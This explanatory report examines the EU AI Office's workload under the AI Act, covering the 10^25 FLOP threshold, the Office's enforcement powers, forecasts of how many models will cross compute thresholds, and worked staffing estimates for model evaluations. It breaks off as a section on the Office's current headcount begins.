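# Building capacity in AI regulators: evaluation staffing and foresight as training compute grows

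## What an AI regulator must do, and why training compute affects its workload

An AI regulator is a public authority that makes AI developers obey the law. It collects information about their models, tests some of them, and can order changes or impose fines. In the European Union, the AI Office does part of this work. It belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the AI Act of 2024, authorities in the member states supervise most AI products, while the Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Marcelin's examples are OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3.

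The Act puts its heaviest duties on the most capable of these models. Whether a model counts as one of them depends largely on how much compute went into training it, and training compute has been growing very fast.

### Training compute and the 10^25 threshold

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One operation is an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers.

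A common rule of thumb puts the training compute of a language model at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter when the model reads a token, and four more to work out how the parameter should change. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the sum is:

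6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The number 1.2 × 10^25 is a 12 followed by 24 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a training run one order of magnitude larger would use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Doubling both a model's parameters and its training text multiplies the compute by four.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large training runs, estimates that the training compute of frontier models has grown by a factor of about 4 to 5 each year. At that pace, compute grows tenfold in roughly a year and a half and by a factor of 64 to 125 in three years. Developers keep paying for more chips, faster chips and longer runs because larger runs have so far produced better models. The improvement has been fairly predictable, with prediction errors falling along a smooth curve as parameters, text and compute grow together.

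Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it from its own plans, before the model exists. Nobody knows what a model can do until somebody tests it, and the tests are slow and open to dispute. Compute is only a rough sign of capability, though, since better algorithms get more out of the same compute.

Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to such capabilities, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic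 risk if it judges the capabilities or impact equivalent.

Article 51 also obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. As of 27 July 2026, the threshold was still 10^25. If it stays there while training runs grow four- or fivefold a year, more and more models will cross it, including models well behind the frontier when released, and the AI Office will have to open a file on each one.

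### The AI Office and the duties it supervises

The European Commission created the AI Office in January 2024, months before the AI Act became law. The *Commission Decision Establishing the European AI Office* (2024) placed it inside the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission's digital department, and under that department's annual management plan, so the Office is not an independent agency. Article 3(47) of the Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission, and wherever the Act names the Office it legally means the Commission. This is why some of the powers below belong on paper to "the AI Office" and others to "the Commission".

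The founding decision gave the Office two kinds of work. It enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it also promotes the use of AI in the European economy. Its structure reflects both. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, it has more than 125 staff, a lead scientific adviser, an adviser for international affairs and six units:

- AI Safety
- Regulation and Compliance
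- Excellence in AI and Robotics
- AI Innovation and Policy Coordination
- AI for Societal Good
- AI in Health and Life Science

The first of these, the safety unit, assesses the most advanced models. Judging by their names, most of the others work on research, industrial or social policy, so the total staff figure is a poor guide to how many people can examine a model.

The Act calls the company that puts a model on the market a "provider", wherever that company is established, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. An office in Brussels must therefore supervise developers whose staff and computers are mostly elsewhere. The duties began on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission's answers to frequent questions give models already on the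 market by then until 2 August 2027, so the duties will take effect for all these older models at once.

Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists what providers must produce: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Providers of free open-source models are exempt from the first two, but every provider must produce the others. Providers must also cooperate with the authorities, and those outside Europe must appoint a representative there.

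Models with systemic risk bring further duties, beginning with a notification. Under *Article 52*, the provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. A developer usually knows how large a training run will be before it finishes, so the Office can hear of a model while it is still being trained. The provider may argue in the same notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its compute, and the Office must then read the argument and accept or reject it. A provider whose model the Commission has designated on its own initiative can ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current.

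After notification, providers have continuing duties under *Article 55*. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model. Because the provider tests the model first, the regulator's basic task is to judge the quality of that testing.

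The Act does not specify what a good evaluation looks like. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills in much of the detail, and most of the relevant providers have signed it. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. Signing does not prove compliance, but it does affect the AI Office's workload. Christoph reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories will receive more trust and other providers should expect more requests for information. A developer that has not signed is therefore likely to take up more of the AI Office's time.

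### What the Office can compel since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission gained formal powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* plays down the change. It says the Office had already been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with developers for a year, regards them as its first tool, and will use formal powers where dialogue is not enough. Those powers form a sequence, though the Office can skip steps.

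The Commission starts with a request for information. Article 91 lets it demand the documentation that the Act requires, plus anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. This power takes the regulator the least work to use because the developer does most of it, but the regulator's staff must still know which questions to ask and understand the replies.

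The next step is evaluation, in which the regulator has the model itself tested. Under *Article 92*, the Office may do this to check a provider's compliance if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It may also do this to investigate the systemic risks of a model with systemic risk, without having to exhaust document requests first. In both cases it must consult the European AI Board, where the member states sit. It can ask for access through an API (a connection that lets outside software send the model inputs and receive its outputs) or by other means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the testing.

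The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted thirteen days before the powers took effect, says that access can extend to the model's weights (its parameters), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are testing. Using such extensive access requires staff who know how to work with model weights and a secure place for them to do it.

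Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to meet its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order measures against a systemic risk only where an evaluation under Article 92 "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern", so it cannot use this power without evaluators. Alternatively, the Commission can make binding any commitments a developer offers during talks. In urgent cases, the July regulation also allows it to take interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding of an infringement.

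The last enforcement step is a fine, which *Article 101* caps at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies to developers that withhold information or access, not the 1% that Christoph describes. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The provider has at least 21 days to answer and a right to see the file. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or raise the fine. To bring such a case, the regulator needs lawyers as well as engineers, and evaluation results that hold up when the developer's own experts challenge them.

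### The scientific panel

The Office has outside help in noticing risks. In 2025 the European Commission adopted rules for a scientific panel of independent experts to support enforcement and advise the Office. The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a model. An alert can lead the Commission to designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, or lead the Office to evaluate one. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work, and the Commission can appoint panel members as evaluators without an open call.

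Under the Act, the Commission "may" designate and the Office "may" evaluate, so the Commission keeps the decision in each case. Still, a serious warning from independent scientists is hard to ignore, so the panel creates work as well as bringing in expertise. Complaints also add work. Since the end of July 2026, companies that build products on another company's model have had a channel for reporting that the model's developer has broken the rules (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

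### What the 2026 Omnibus added

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The amendment postponed some rules, but its main effect on the AI Office was to extend the office's remit to AI *systems* as well as models. A model becomes a system when a developer adds components such as a user interface. A chatbot, for example, is a system that runs on a general-purpose model.

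The Office is now the only supervisor of two categories of AI systems. The first is systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or another company in its corporate group. The second is systems that are, or form part of, very large online platforms or search engines under EU law. National authorities still supervise some systems in the first category, including those in regulated products such as medical devices, and those that police forces, border authorities and banks provide.

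With the remit came new tasks and powers:

- The Office receives reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems in its remit.
- When a national authority asks it to look into a suspected infringement, it must say within four months whether it will act.
- It is responsible for checking certain high-risk systems before they reach the market, though outside testing bodies will do the checks and the developers will pay for them.
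- It may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms.
- It may charge periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance.
- It may run a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised setting in which companies try out new systems.

The inspection power covers systems only. Articles 91 to 93 contain no right to walk into the offices of a model developer.

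Some of this load will arrive later, because the main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 for one group and August 2028 for the other. Lawmakers recognised the staffing problem and added a paragraph to the Act saying the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources". A recital (an explanatory clause without binding force) also calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. Neither gives a number, and both are subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure. Christoph, writing before the text was final, expected the extra responsibilities to worsen an existing shortage.

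### Regulators and evaluation institutes

Several governments have set up bodies that test advanced models without enforcing any law. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Both test mostly by agreement. A developer lets them examine a model, often before release, and they share what they find. They are useful comparisons for the safety unit because they do much the same technical work and compete for much the same people.

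The comparison has limits, however. An institute can turn down a model when its staff are busy, but it can do little if a developer refuses access. The AI Office can insist on access but has less control over its workload, because it receives notifications when developers train large models, and alerts and complaints when other people see a problem. An institute only has to persuade the developer and the government that reads its findings, while the Office may have to defend its findings in court. A regulator therefore probably needs more staff per model than an institute, with a different mix of skills.

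The practical problem for a small office with this remit is capacity. The Office must work out how many staff it needs, given the number of models likely to cross the threshold, and which models they should examine first, since they cannot examine them all. It must also foresee problems early enough to prepare, which is hard if training compute grows tenfold every year and a half and hiring an expert can take a good part of that time.

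## Forecasting how many models will fall in scope

To decide how many staff to hire, the AI Office needs a forecast of its caseload. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) seems to contain the first detailed public one. It forecasts how many models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the AI Act, will have been released by the end of each year up to 2028. It does the same for 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025.

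Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is only a first filter. A regulator can therefore use a forecast of how many models will exceed a compute threshold to estimate how many it will have to review, but not how many of them are dangerous.

### From total compute to a number of models

Kumar and Manning estimate how much compute the whole AI industry will have and how many models of each size it could train, rather than simply extending past model counts into the future. They reason that total compute firmly limits the number of large models and is fairly simple to forecast. For past patterns, they used 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. They left out 2024 because the database takes some months to catch up with new releases.

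The calculation starts with growth in the compute available for all AI work. In the database, total training compute grew 6.3-fold a year. Romeo Dean, in a forecast for the AI 2027 scenario, arrived at a slower 3.4-fold: more and better chips multiply the available compute by 2.25 a year, and AI's share of it grows by half each year. Kumar and Manning gave Dean's figure three times the weight of the historical one:

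0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1

They describe this weighting as subjective. To reflect the uncertainty, they also let the growth rate vary at random around 4.1.

Only part of this compute trains models that developers later release. The rest runs existing models for customers (inference) or goes into research experiments. Kumar and Manning put the training share at 40% in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

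Kumar and Manning next need the size of the year's largest training run. In 2020 GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the training compute in the database, while in 2022 the largest model, Minerva, accounted for 15%. They let the largest model's share vary between 5% and 50%. For 2025 onward, they made low values more likely because they expect more companies to train models at the largest scale.

The remaining compute has to go to smaller models, and here the past pattern is surprisingly regular. If *m* is a model's size as a fraction of the year's largest, and *A(m)* is the share of training compute that goes to models of that size or smaller, then:

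A(m) = m^k

The exponent *k* has stayed between about 0.9 and 1.1. When *k* is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest use 90% of all training compute, and those between a tenth and a hundredth of the largest use 9%. In 2023, when the largest model was Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the actual shares were 90% and 8.6%.

Finally, the program draws models at random for each size group until the group's compute is used up, then counts the models above each threshold. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median of those runs, with the 90% interval in brackets.

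| Kumar and Manning's forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Models above 10^27 FLOP, total by year's end | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest so far | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

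The top three rows are running totals of all models developers have released, including those since withdrawn. A regulator planning its work also needs to know how many new models will arrive each year. Subtracting each median from the next gives 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028, or almost one a week by then.

These yearly figures are approximate because the median simulation run at the end of 2026 is usually not the median run a year later, so the difference between the two medians need not equal the median number of new models. The same subtraction at the upper end of the interval gives 55, 82 and 105 new models, so a regulator that hired for the median could face about twice the work it had planned for.

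### Why a fixed line catches more models each year

The bottom row of the table hardly changes from year to year, while the others climb steeply. A simplified version of an example in Kumar and Manning's appendix shows why. Suppose the industry uses a total of *T* FLOP for training in a year, and the largest run takes a share *s* of it. Models within a factor of ten of the largest receive 90% of *T*. A typical model in this group is about a third of the size of the largest, or more exactly *sT* divided by the square root of ten. The number of models in the group is then:

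0.9T ÷ (sT ÷ √10) ≈ 2.8 ÷ s

*T* drops out of the result, so the number of models near the frontier depends only on the largest run's share of the industry's compute, not on the total. If that share is 16%, near the middle of Kumar and Manning's range, the formula gives about 18 models, close to the 14 to 16 in their full simulation. A share of 5% gives nearly 60 models and a share of 50% gives about 6, which explains why the intervals in the bottom row are so wide.

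The group below receives a tenth of the compute, but its models are also a tenth of the size, so it contains about the same number of models, as does each tenfold step further down. A threshold that always covers the top step will therefore catch a stable number of models, while a fixed threshold covers another full step each time the frontier moves up tenfold. With training compute growing three- or fourfold a year, the frontier rises about half a step a year or slightly more. This adds eight to ten models to each year's arrivals, which matches the medians.

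The total number of models above a fixed compute threshold therefore also grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. Kumar and Manning's median estimate of the number above 10^25 FLOP nearly doubles in 2025 but rises by only 41% in 2028.

Kumar and Manning call a threshold that moves with the largest model "frontier-connected". In their example, the regulator looks up the largest existing model every three months, and any model trained in the following three months is in scope if it is at least a tenth as large. Epoch AI instead counts a model as frontier if it was among the five largest in its database when it was released.

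*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for a study commissioned by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommended using compute thresholds to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. By the end of 2024, more than 20 models had already exceeded the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change that threshold or add others by delegated act, a legal amendment it adopts itself, so any long-range forecast of the Office's caseload also involves a guess about what the Commission will do.

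A frontier-relative threshold keeps the caseload steadier but makes it harder to predict whether a particular model will be in scope. Before February 2025, the largest model in Epoch's published estimates was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest model's training compute would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP. After xAI released Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, the next update would have raised the threshold ninefold to 4.6 × 10^25. A new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) would then have been out of scope because of another company's release. The regulator would also need to know how much compute was used to train the largest model, which developers often keep secret.

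### How well the forecast has held up

Kumar and Manning tested their method by applying it to 2020 through 2023 and comparing the results with the database. Every count in the database fell inside the method's 90% interval. At the end of 2023, for example, the database contained 19 models above 10^24 FLOP, while the method gave a median of 22 and an interval of 13 to 44.

Kumar and Manning regard this as considerable evidence for their forecast, but it is weaker than it sounds because they used data from those same years to set up the method. For the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the test also covers only one year, since no model exceeded the threshold before 2023. Four models did that year, which matched the method's median estimate. The method underestimated the number of models near the frontier. Its median was 9 models within a factor of ten of the largest in each of 2021, 2022 and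 2023, while the database lists 19, 16 and 11.

Epoch AI published a second forecast, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), about a month later. It first projects how much developers will spend on hardware for the largest training run, how much computing a dollar will buy and how long the run will last. It then assumes that the number of notable models will keep growing by 18% a year and distributes them by size according to the pattern since 2010.

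Epoch's test was stricter because it withheld the later data from its forecasting model. With data only up to 2022, the model's predictions of the number of new AI models in 2024 were off by five on average across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, they were off by 8.5.

Epoch's central estimate is that 10 models will exceed the 10^26 FLOP training compute threshold by the start of 2026, about 30 a year later and 80 by the start of 2028. Kumar and Manning's medians for the same dates are 7, 24 and 47. The forecasts are close for 2026 but then diverge, and Epoch's 2028 figure is at the top of Kumar and Manning's interval. Epoch's own scenarios also differ widely, at about 10 and 80 models by 2027 and 61 and 528 by 2030. Both teams took their past data from the same database, so their rough agreement is not evidence that the data are sound.

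Actual counts give some support for the early part of the forecast. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2024 was 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24. The match is partly built in, because they had set the size of the largest 2024 model to its recorded value. Epoch's list has since grown to 33 models, the newest from around mid-2025. The midpoint between Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34, so the forecast was close to the count at that point. Epoch also names 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule out.

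Epoch does not seem to have published a count for the period since mid-2025, so nobody outside the companies and the Commission can say whether the total is on track for 77 models by the end of 2026, or for 51 or 119.

### When developers do not say how much compute they used

Epoch's list shows how little the public knows even about well-known models. Epoch took the training compute figure directly from the developer's announcement for only one of the 33 models, Inflection-2. It rates nine estimates as high-precision, mostly because the developer had published the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Another 14 are low-precision and 10 are speculative. Epoch gives no figure for eight of the speculative ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It infers that they are above the line from how well they perform and how much hardware their developers own.

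When a developer has published too little about a model, Epoch often estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch uses models whose compute is known to draw a curve relating compute to score, then finds the compute that the model's score implies. The final estimate is the median across benchmarks. When Epoch tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Claude 3 Opus is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so an error of that size could put the true figure anywhere from 0.7 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^25, on either side of the legal threshold.

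The method becomes less accurate over time because newer models reach the same score with less compute, so a curve fitted to older models overstates how much the newer ones used. Epoch does not apply it to reasoning models such as o1, which do much of their computing while they answer. Epoch also observes that frontier developers have tended to publish fewer training details in recent years. Outside forecasters will often have to guess whether closed models released in 2026 are above the compute threshold, and those guesses become data for the next forecast.

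### What else could throw the forecast off

The database biases the forecast because it includes only notable models. A model can qualify as notable if, for example, many researchers cite it, many people use it, or it cost more than $1 million to train. Models near the frontier almost always qualify, but smaller ones often do not. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had a compute estimate.

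A model with 10^25 FLOP costs millions of dollars to train, so it should qualify for the database on cost alone for some years yet. The bias still affects the forecast for 10^25, because Kumar and Manning predict the number of future models well below the frontier from how many such models the database recorded between 2017 and 2023, and it missed many. By 2028 they expect the largest model to exceed 10^28 FLOP, more than a thousand times the AI Act's threshold. Their count for 2028 therefore depends heavily on the records of models well below the frontier, which are the data they trust least.

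They also published results under other assumptions:

| Assumption | Models above 10^25 FLOP by end of 2026 | By end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Historical growth of 6.3 times a year counts for half | 90 (59–146) | 195 (115–363) |
| Largest run tends to take a bigger share | 67 (47–116) | 137 (88–287) |
| 70–90% of compute goes to training | 114 (71–172) | 221 (132–380) |
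| Smaller models get much more of the compute (k from 0.5 to 0.7) | 106 (70–155) | 359 (205–637) |

The bottom row shows one possible correction for the missing smaller models, which more than doubles the median for 2028. An increase that large is more plausible than it may seem, because models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP use well under 1% of all training compute by 2028 in the main forecast. Training twice as many would therefore add less than 1% to the total. The correction is rough, though, and its estimate for the end of 2024 is slightly low, at 15 to 23 models when Epoch had already found 24.

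The row with 70–90% going to training deserves less weight. It starts from 46 models at the end of 2024, almost twice the number on record. Kumar and Manning also give the same figures for a milder version of the smaller-models scenario, so one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

Developers could also change how they divide compute between training and inference. Dean expected training's share to fall to 20% by the end of 2027, but Kumar and Manning considered that too aggressive. If Dean is right, the drop from 30% to 20% would lower the frontier by a factor of 1.5, which is less than a fifth of a tenfold step on a log scale. The effect on the 2028 count would be modest, with only about three fewer new models a year.

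Compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to classify. In this training, a model produces many answers and developers adjust its parameters to favour the ones that score well. Much of the compute goes to generating answers, which resembles inference but serves to train the model. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model on text and then 5 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning. The model exceeds the AI Act's threshold only if most of the reinforcement learning compute counts. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that contributes directly to changing the parameters, unless a specific exclusion applies. Companies and forecasters that use different counting rules will get different totals for the same models.

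Modified models are another source of uncertainty. Epoch counts only models that involve a new training run, so it does not count DeepSeek-R1 separately from DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained further to build R1. According to Epoch, EU guidelines treat a modified model as distinct if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model the size of GPT-4, which Epoch puts at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, that would take more than 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Few companies other than the leading developers are likely to use that much compute to modify someone else's model. The leading developers could reach the threshold more easily, and Erben and colleagues note that these developers' frequent updates already make it hard to tell a new model from a new version.

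Some models will never reach the EU market, which lowers the count. Five of the 33 on Epoch's list come from Chinese developers or from the Saudi company Aramco. If none of those five is available in the EU, the count falls by about 15%. Kumar and Manning point out that the rules might also persuade some companies to keep a model out of Europe. They were unsure whether video generators such as OpenAI's Sora would count as general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the Commission's guidelines have since included them, covering models above 10^23 FLOP that can generate language or turn text into images or video.

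There is also no good basis for forecasting how often the Commission will designate models below the compute threshold. Citing an internal document, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission had put off work on the designation criteria. That suggests few such designations in the near future.

Together, these errors are more likely to make the median too low than too high, increasingly so towards 2028. The interval is a reasonable basis for planning for 2026 and 2027. For 2028, it would be safer to treat 165 as a low estimate, provided the threshold doesn't change.

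### What the Commission knows and has not published

The AI Office does not have to rely on outside estimates, because Article 52 (in the European Commission's edition) requires a provider's notification to include the information showing that the model meets the condition for classification as a systemic-risk model. The Office should therefore have compute figures for models whose compute Epoch can only estimate. As of early October 2026, neither the number of notifications nor the required list of systemic-risk models appears to be public.

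The Office's first formal requests for information give a partial view of how many models are in scope. The Office sent them in late August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, but does not say how many such providers there were.

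Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the Office, according to Mondaq. These companies make general-purpose models of any size, so their number is a poor guide to how many models exceed 10^25 FLOP. It does show that the Office has a second, larger caseload of providers with lighter duties. Epoch knew of 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, which gives a rough idea of how large that caseload could become, although some of the models may be too specialised to count or unavailable in the EU.

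Yearly averages do not show the bulge in caseload in August 2027, when the grace period for older models ends. Up to about 30 older models, less any that their developers have withdrawn by then, will add to that year's 40 or so new ones.

Models also cluster by developer. Just 12 developers made the 33 models on Epoch's list, and three of them, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made 19. A regulator that already knows a company's safety procedures has less to learn when the company's next model arrives. Epoch says the number of developers is worth forecasting, but neither forecast includes it.

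The Office could make better short-term forecasts with its own records. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify it when they commit resources to a large training run, before the run begins. The Office would then know months ahead which models were coming and roughly how large they would be. For longer-term forecasts, it would still need a method like Kumar and Manning's, but it could fit that method to the models on the EU market and to compute figures reported by developers.

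## Estimating the staff needed and comparing it with the staff in post

Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028. How many people the AI Office should hire also depends on what it does for each model and how long that work takes. Two people might read a developer's documents in a fortnight, while testing the model could take a team months.

### From caseload to headcount

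Any organisation with a regular flow of cases can estimate its staffing in the same way. It lists its tasks and estimates how many person-weeks one case of each takes, a person-week being one person's work for one week. It multiplies these by the number of cases it expects in a year, adds up the results, and divides by the number of weeks that one employee can spend on casework. Finally, it adds the people whose work does not depend on the number of cases:

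staff = (n₁t₁ + n₂t₂ + …) ÷ w + F

Here *n* is the yearly number of cases for a task, *t* is the person-weeks per case, *w* is the productive weeks per employee and *F* is the staff in fixed functions. The result is in full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half-time count as one.

For the AI Office, the list of tasks is fairly long:

| Task | What determines the number of cases |
|---|---|
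| Checking notifications, including arguments that a model poses no systemic risk | New models above the compute threshold |
| Desk reviews (checking documents without testing the model) | Models that the Office decides not to test |
| Full evaluations | Models that the Office decides to test |
| Handling incident reports, complaints and qualified alerts | Events outside the Office's control |
| Sending requests for information to smaller providers | Providers of general-purpose models of any size |
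| Issuing orders, negotiating commitments and imposing fines | Infringements, and how hard developers contest them |
| Supervising AI systems | Systems that the 2026 Omnibus put in the Office's remit |

The Office's first formal requests for information give an idea of what a desk review involves. According to Mondaq, the Office asked developers about the security of their models, independent external evaluations, and how they monitor models on the market. Staff then have to read the answers and judge whether they are good enough.

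Fixed functions include legal advice, information security and management. The Office also has to keep its test methods current, since a test that was hard for last year's models may be too easy for this year's. It has standing policy work, such as the codes of practice that the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists among its responsibilities. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* puts the Office's total responsibilities at well over 100. A headcount that covers only evaluations will therefore be too low.

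### A worked example for 2028

The example below assumes that a full evaluation takes 60 person-weeks, a desk review takes 4, and each person has 42 productive weeks a year, leaving 10 for holidays, sickness and training. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any evaluator's records.

Testing could take 40 of the 60 person-weeks, or ten for each of the four threats that the Commission has singled out. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on reporting by Politico, lists these threats as help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and mass manipulation. Setting up access and a secure test environment might take 6 person-weeks, writing and checking the report 8, and dealing with the developer's response 6.

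Fully evaluating all 48 new models would then need:

48 × 60 ÷ 42 ≈ 69 people

Suppose instead that the Office fully evaluates only the 15 models nearest the frontier, which is Kumar and Manning's median for models within a factor of ten of the largest, and desk-reviews the other 33:

(15 × 60 + 33 × 4) ÷ 42 ≈ 25 people

The next table shows how these results change with the assumptions. The last column adds an assumed 15 people for fixed functions.

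| Plan for the 48 new models of 2028 | Person-weeks | Staff for evaluations and reviews | With fixed functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation of all 48 | 2,880 | 69 | 84 |
| 15 full evaluations, 33 desk reviews | 1,032 | 25 | 40 |
| The same, but a full evaluation takes 120 person-weeks | 1,932 | 46 | 61 |
| 35 full evaluations, 13 desk reviews | 2,152 | 51 | 66 |
| 35 full evaluations of 120 person-weeks, 13 desk reviews | 4,252 | 101 | 116 |

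Full evaluations take up nearly nine-tenths of the work in the 25-person plan, so doubling the time for each one would add 21 people, compared with three for doubling the time for a desk review. The number of models near the frontier matters even more. Kumar and Manning's 90% interval for 2028 is 7 to 35 models, which would require between 14 and 51 staff for evaluations and reviews.

If the Office tests only models near the frontier, the staff it needs barely changes over the three years, even though the number of models grows. The same calculation with the medians for 2026 and 2027 gives 23 and 25 people. Evaluating every new model would take 46 people in 2026, 57 in 2027 and 69 in 2028. This comparison assumes that an evaluation takes as long in 2028 as it does in 2026, which is doubtful because evaluators have more to test as models become able to carry out longer and more varied tasks.

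August 2027 will be an exception because the grace period for about 30 older models ends at once. Desk reviews of all 30 would take 120 person-weeks, or about three people for a year. Full evaluations would take 1,800 person-weeks, or 43 people for a year.

The table also leaves out disputes. If the Office brought two contested cases a year and each took 100 person-weeks, it would need about five more people, mostly lawyers. Complaints and incident reports would add to the staff needed, and the Office has little control over how many it gets.

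### Why the average is not enough

The start and end dates of a test do not show how much staff time it took, because 60 person-weeks could mean six people working for ten weeks or twenty people working for three. To replace the assumed 60 with a measured figure, the Office would need its evaluators to record their hours. Even the first few cases would improve the estimate considerably.

The timing of evaluations affects how many staff are needed, because models do not arrive at even intervals. Suppose a team of six takes ten weeks over each evaluation and 15 models arrive at random times during the year. If every evaluation starts as soon as the model arrives, about three will be under way on average. About a sixth of the time, however, five or more will be under way, which requires at least 30 people. An office with 25 would then have to delay or shorten some tests. Developers also tend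 to respond to one another's releases with their own, so real arrivals are probably more bunched than random ones.

A shortage in one specialism can also hold up the whole programme. In the breakdown above, testing for chemical, biological and nuclear risks takes ten person-weeks per model. Two specialists in that field together have 84 productive weeks a year, enough for eight models. Hiring ten more cybersecurity experts would not raise that number. This may be a problem in Brussels. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity".

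The formula also assumes that every post is filled. If 15% of posts are vacant, an office that needs 25 people must create about 29 posts. New recruits take time to become useful, and training them takes up some of their experienced colleagues' time.

### How many people the AI Office has

Published headcounts for the AI Office differ widely. Some cover the whole Office and others only one or two units, and some include posts not yet filled.

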